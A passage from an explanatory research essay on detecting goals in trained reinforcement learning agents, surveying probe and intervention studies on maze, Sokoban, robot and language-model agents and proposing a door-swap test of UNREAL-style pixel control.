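Kenton and colleagues model an actor and its critic as two agents. The actor aims to choose the action the critic rates highest, and the critic aims to predict the reward accurately. They warn that treating the critic as the only agent would wrongly suggest the system isn't trying to influence reward. They assume that each part does what its objective requires, but the actor in CoinRun stopped doing so when the wall became passable.

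The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a model of the brain that also separates prediction from steering, with many learned predictors working side by side. One estimates how good the current thought or plan is, and the brain keeps or drops the thought accordingly. Others make forecasts that prepare the body, for example by triggering salivation before food arrives. A predictor's role depends on its connections, so most predictors can be accurate and useful without steering. In this model, UNREAL's control heads would not steer. But this separation concerns outputs, and the robot's auxiliary head changed the robot's behaviour through a feature that the policy also used.

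### Looking for goals inside trained agents

Researchers can also look for goals in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while running. A common method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from these activations. The probe may succeed even if the network doesn't use that information. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) therefore treats interventions, in which researchers change the activations and observe the output, as an important check.

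A network can also represent goals because it is predicting someone else's behaviour. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a model learned from recordings of goal-directed behaviour with no labels for the subgoals. Probes could predict the current subgoal with about 50% accuracy from the model's deeper layers, compared with about 30% from earlier layers. Representing subgoals helps the model predict what the recorded agent will do next, so finding these representations doesn't show that the model pursues any subgoals.

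In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) intervened on an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in the top-right corner of mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted the agent's destination with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

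They identified 11 groups of activations that tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced these with activations from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely action at a fork changed in 40% of cases. Replacements from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

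This experiment is similar to the swap. When the represented position of the cheese changes, the agent often heads toward the new position. The activations must therefore help set a destination, because a general bias to the right would not change with the represented position.

Interventions can also change an agent's plan without changing its goal. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their probes could predict which squares the agent would later cross and where it would push the boxes. The researchers then built levels with a short and a long route, and altered the agent's activations to favour the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long route in 90 to 99% of attempts, compared with about 28 to 34% for random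 alterations of similar size. When the routes were for pushing a box, it took the long one in 56 to 81% of attempts, compared with 4 to 32% for random alterations.

An attempt counted as successful only if the agent still solved the puzzle, so the altered activations controlled how the agent got the boxes to the targets, but getting them there was still its goal. A test of an auxiliary head needs to make the same distinction, because an agent can use a prediction as information about a route without trying to bring about what is predicted.

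*ManipScope* (2026) tested robot controllers that represent predicted future scenes. The experimenters replaced these representations with ones from a run with a different instruction, keeping the inputs and random noise the same. The robot's actions changed, but the experiment did not establish that they shifted towards the other instruction's target. The paper therefore recommends judging an intervention by the direction of its effect. The first robot turns right in response to a changed feature, but that is not enough to show that it has a goal.

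Behavioural tests of language models have the same difficulty. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the language model GPT-OSS-20B in a grid and told it to reach a goal square. In one version the grid contained a key but no door, so the key had no use. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. It may have learned to pursue keys, or the word "key" in the instructions may have made those moves more likely. The researchers say there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems, and recommend combining behavioural tests with probes.

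### The swap in an UNREAL-style agent

None of these experiments applied the swap to an agent with UNREAL's control heads. The room-changing agent in Montezuma's Revenge played an unaltered game. Langosco and colleagues' agents had no auxiliary heads, so an auxiliary head can't explain what they pursued.

A suitable test could use two doors that earn the same main reward, one leading to a room with flickering walls and the other to a still room. Some agents would train with pixel control and some without it. The experimenters would then swap the rooms for half of each group and continue training all the agents. If pixel control had only biased the features towards one door, the agents should not consistently choose whichever door leads to the flickering room. If it had made pixel change a goal, agents with pixel control should choose that room more often than those without it.

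UNREAL's policy never receives pixel change as a reward, which is a reason to expect no such pursuit. But the keys were pursued even though they never earned a reward either. In many games, picking something up both earns points and changes the screen. Pixel control trains features that show which action will change the screen, and the policy could learn to rely on them because they are available early and usually predict reward. Such an agent would follow the flicker from one door to the other, even though its policy had been updated only for the main reward. Including some training levels where screen changes don't coincide with reward might prevent this, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.
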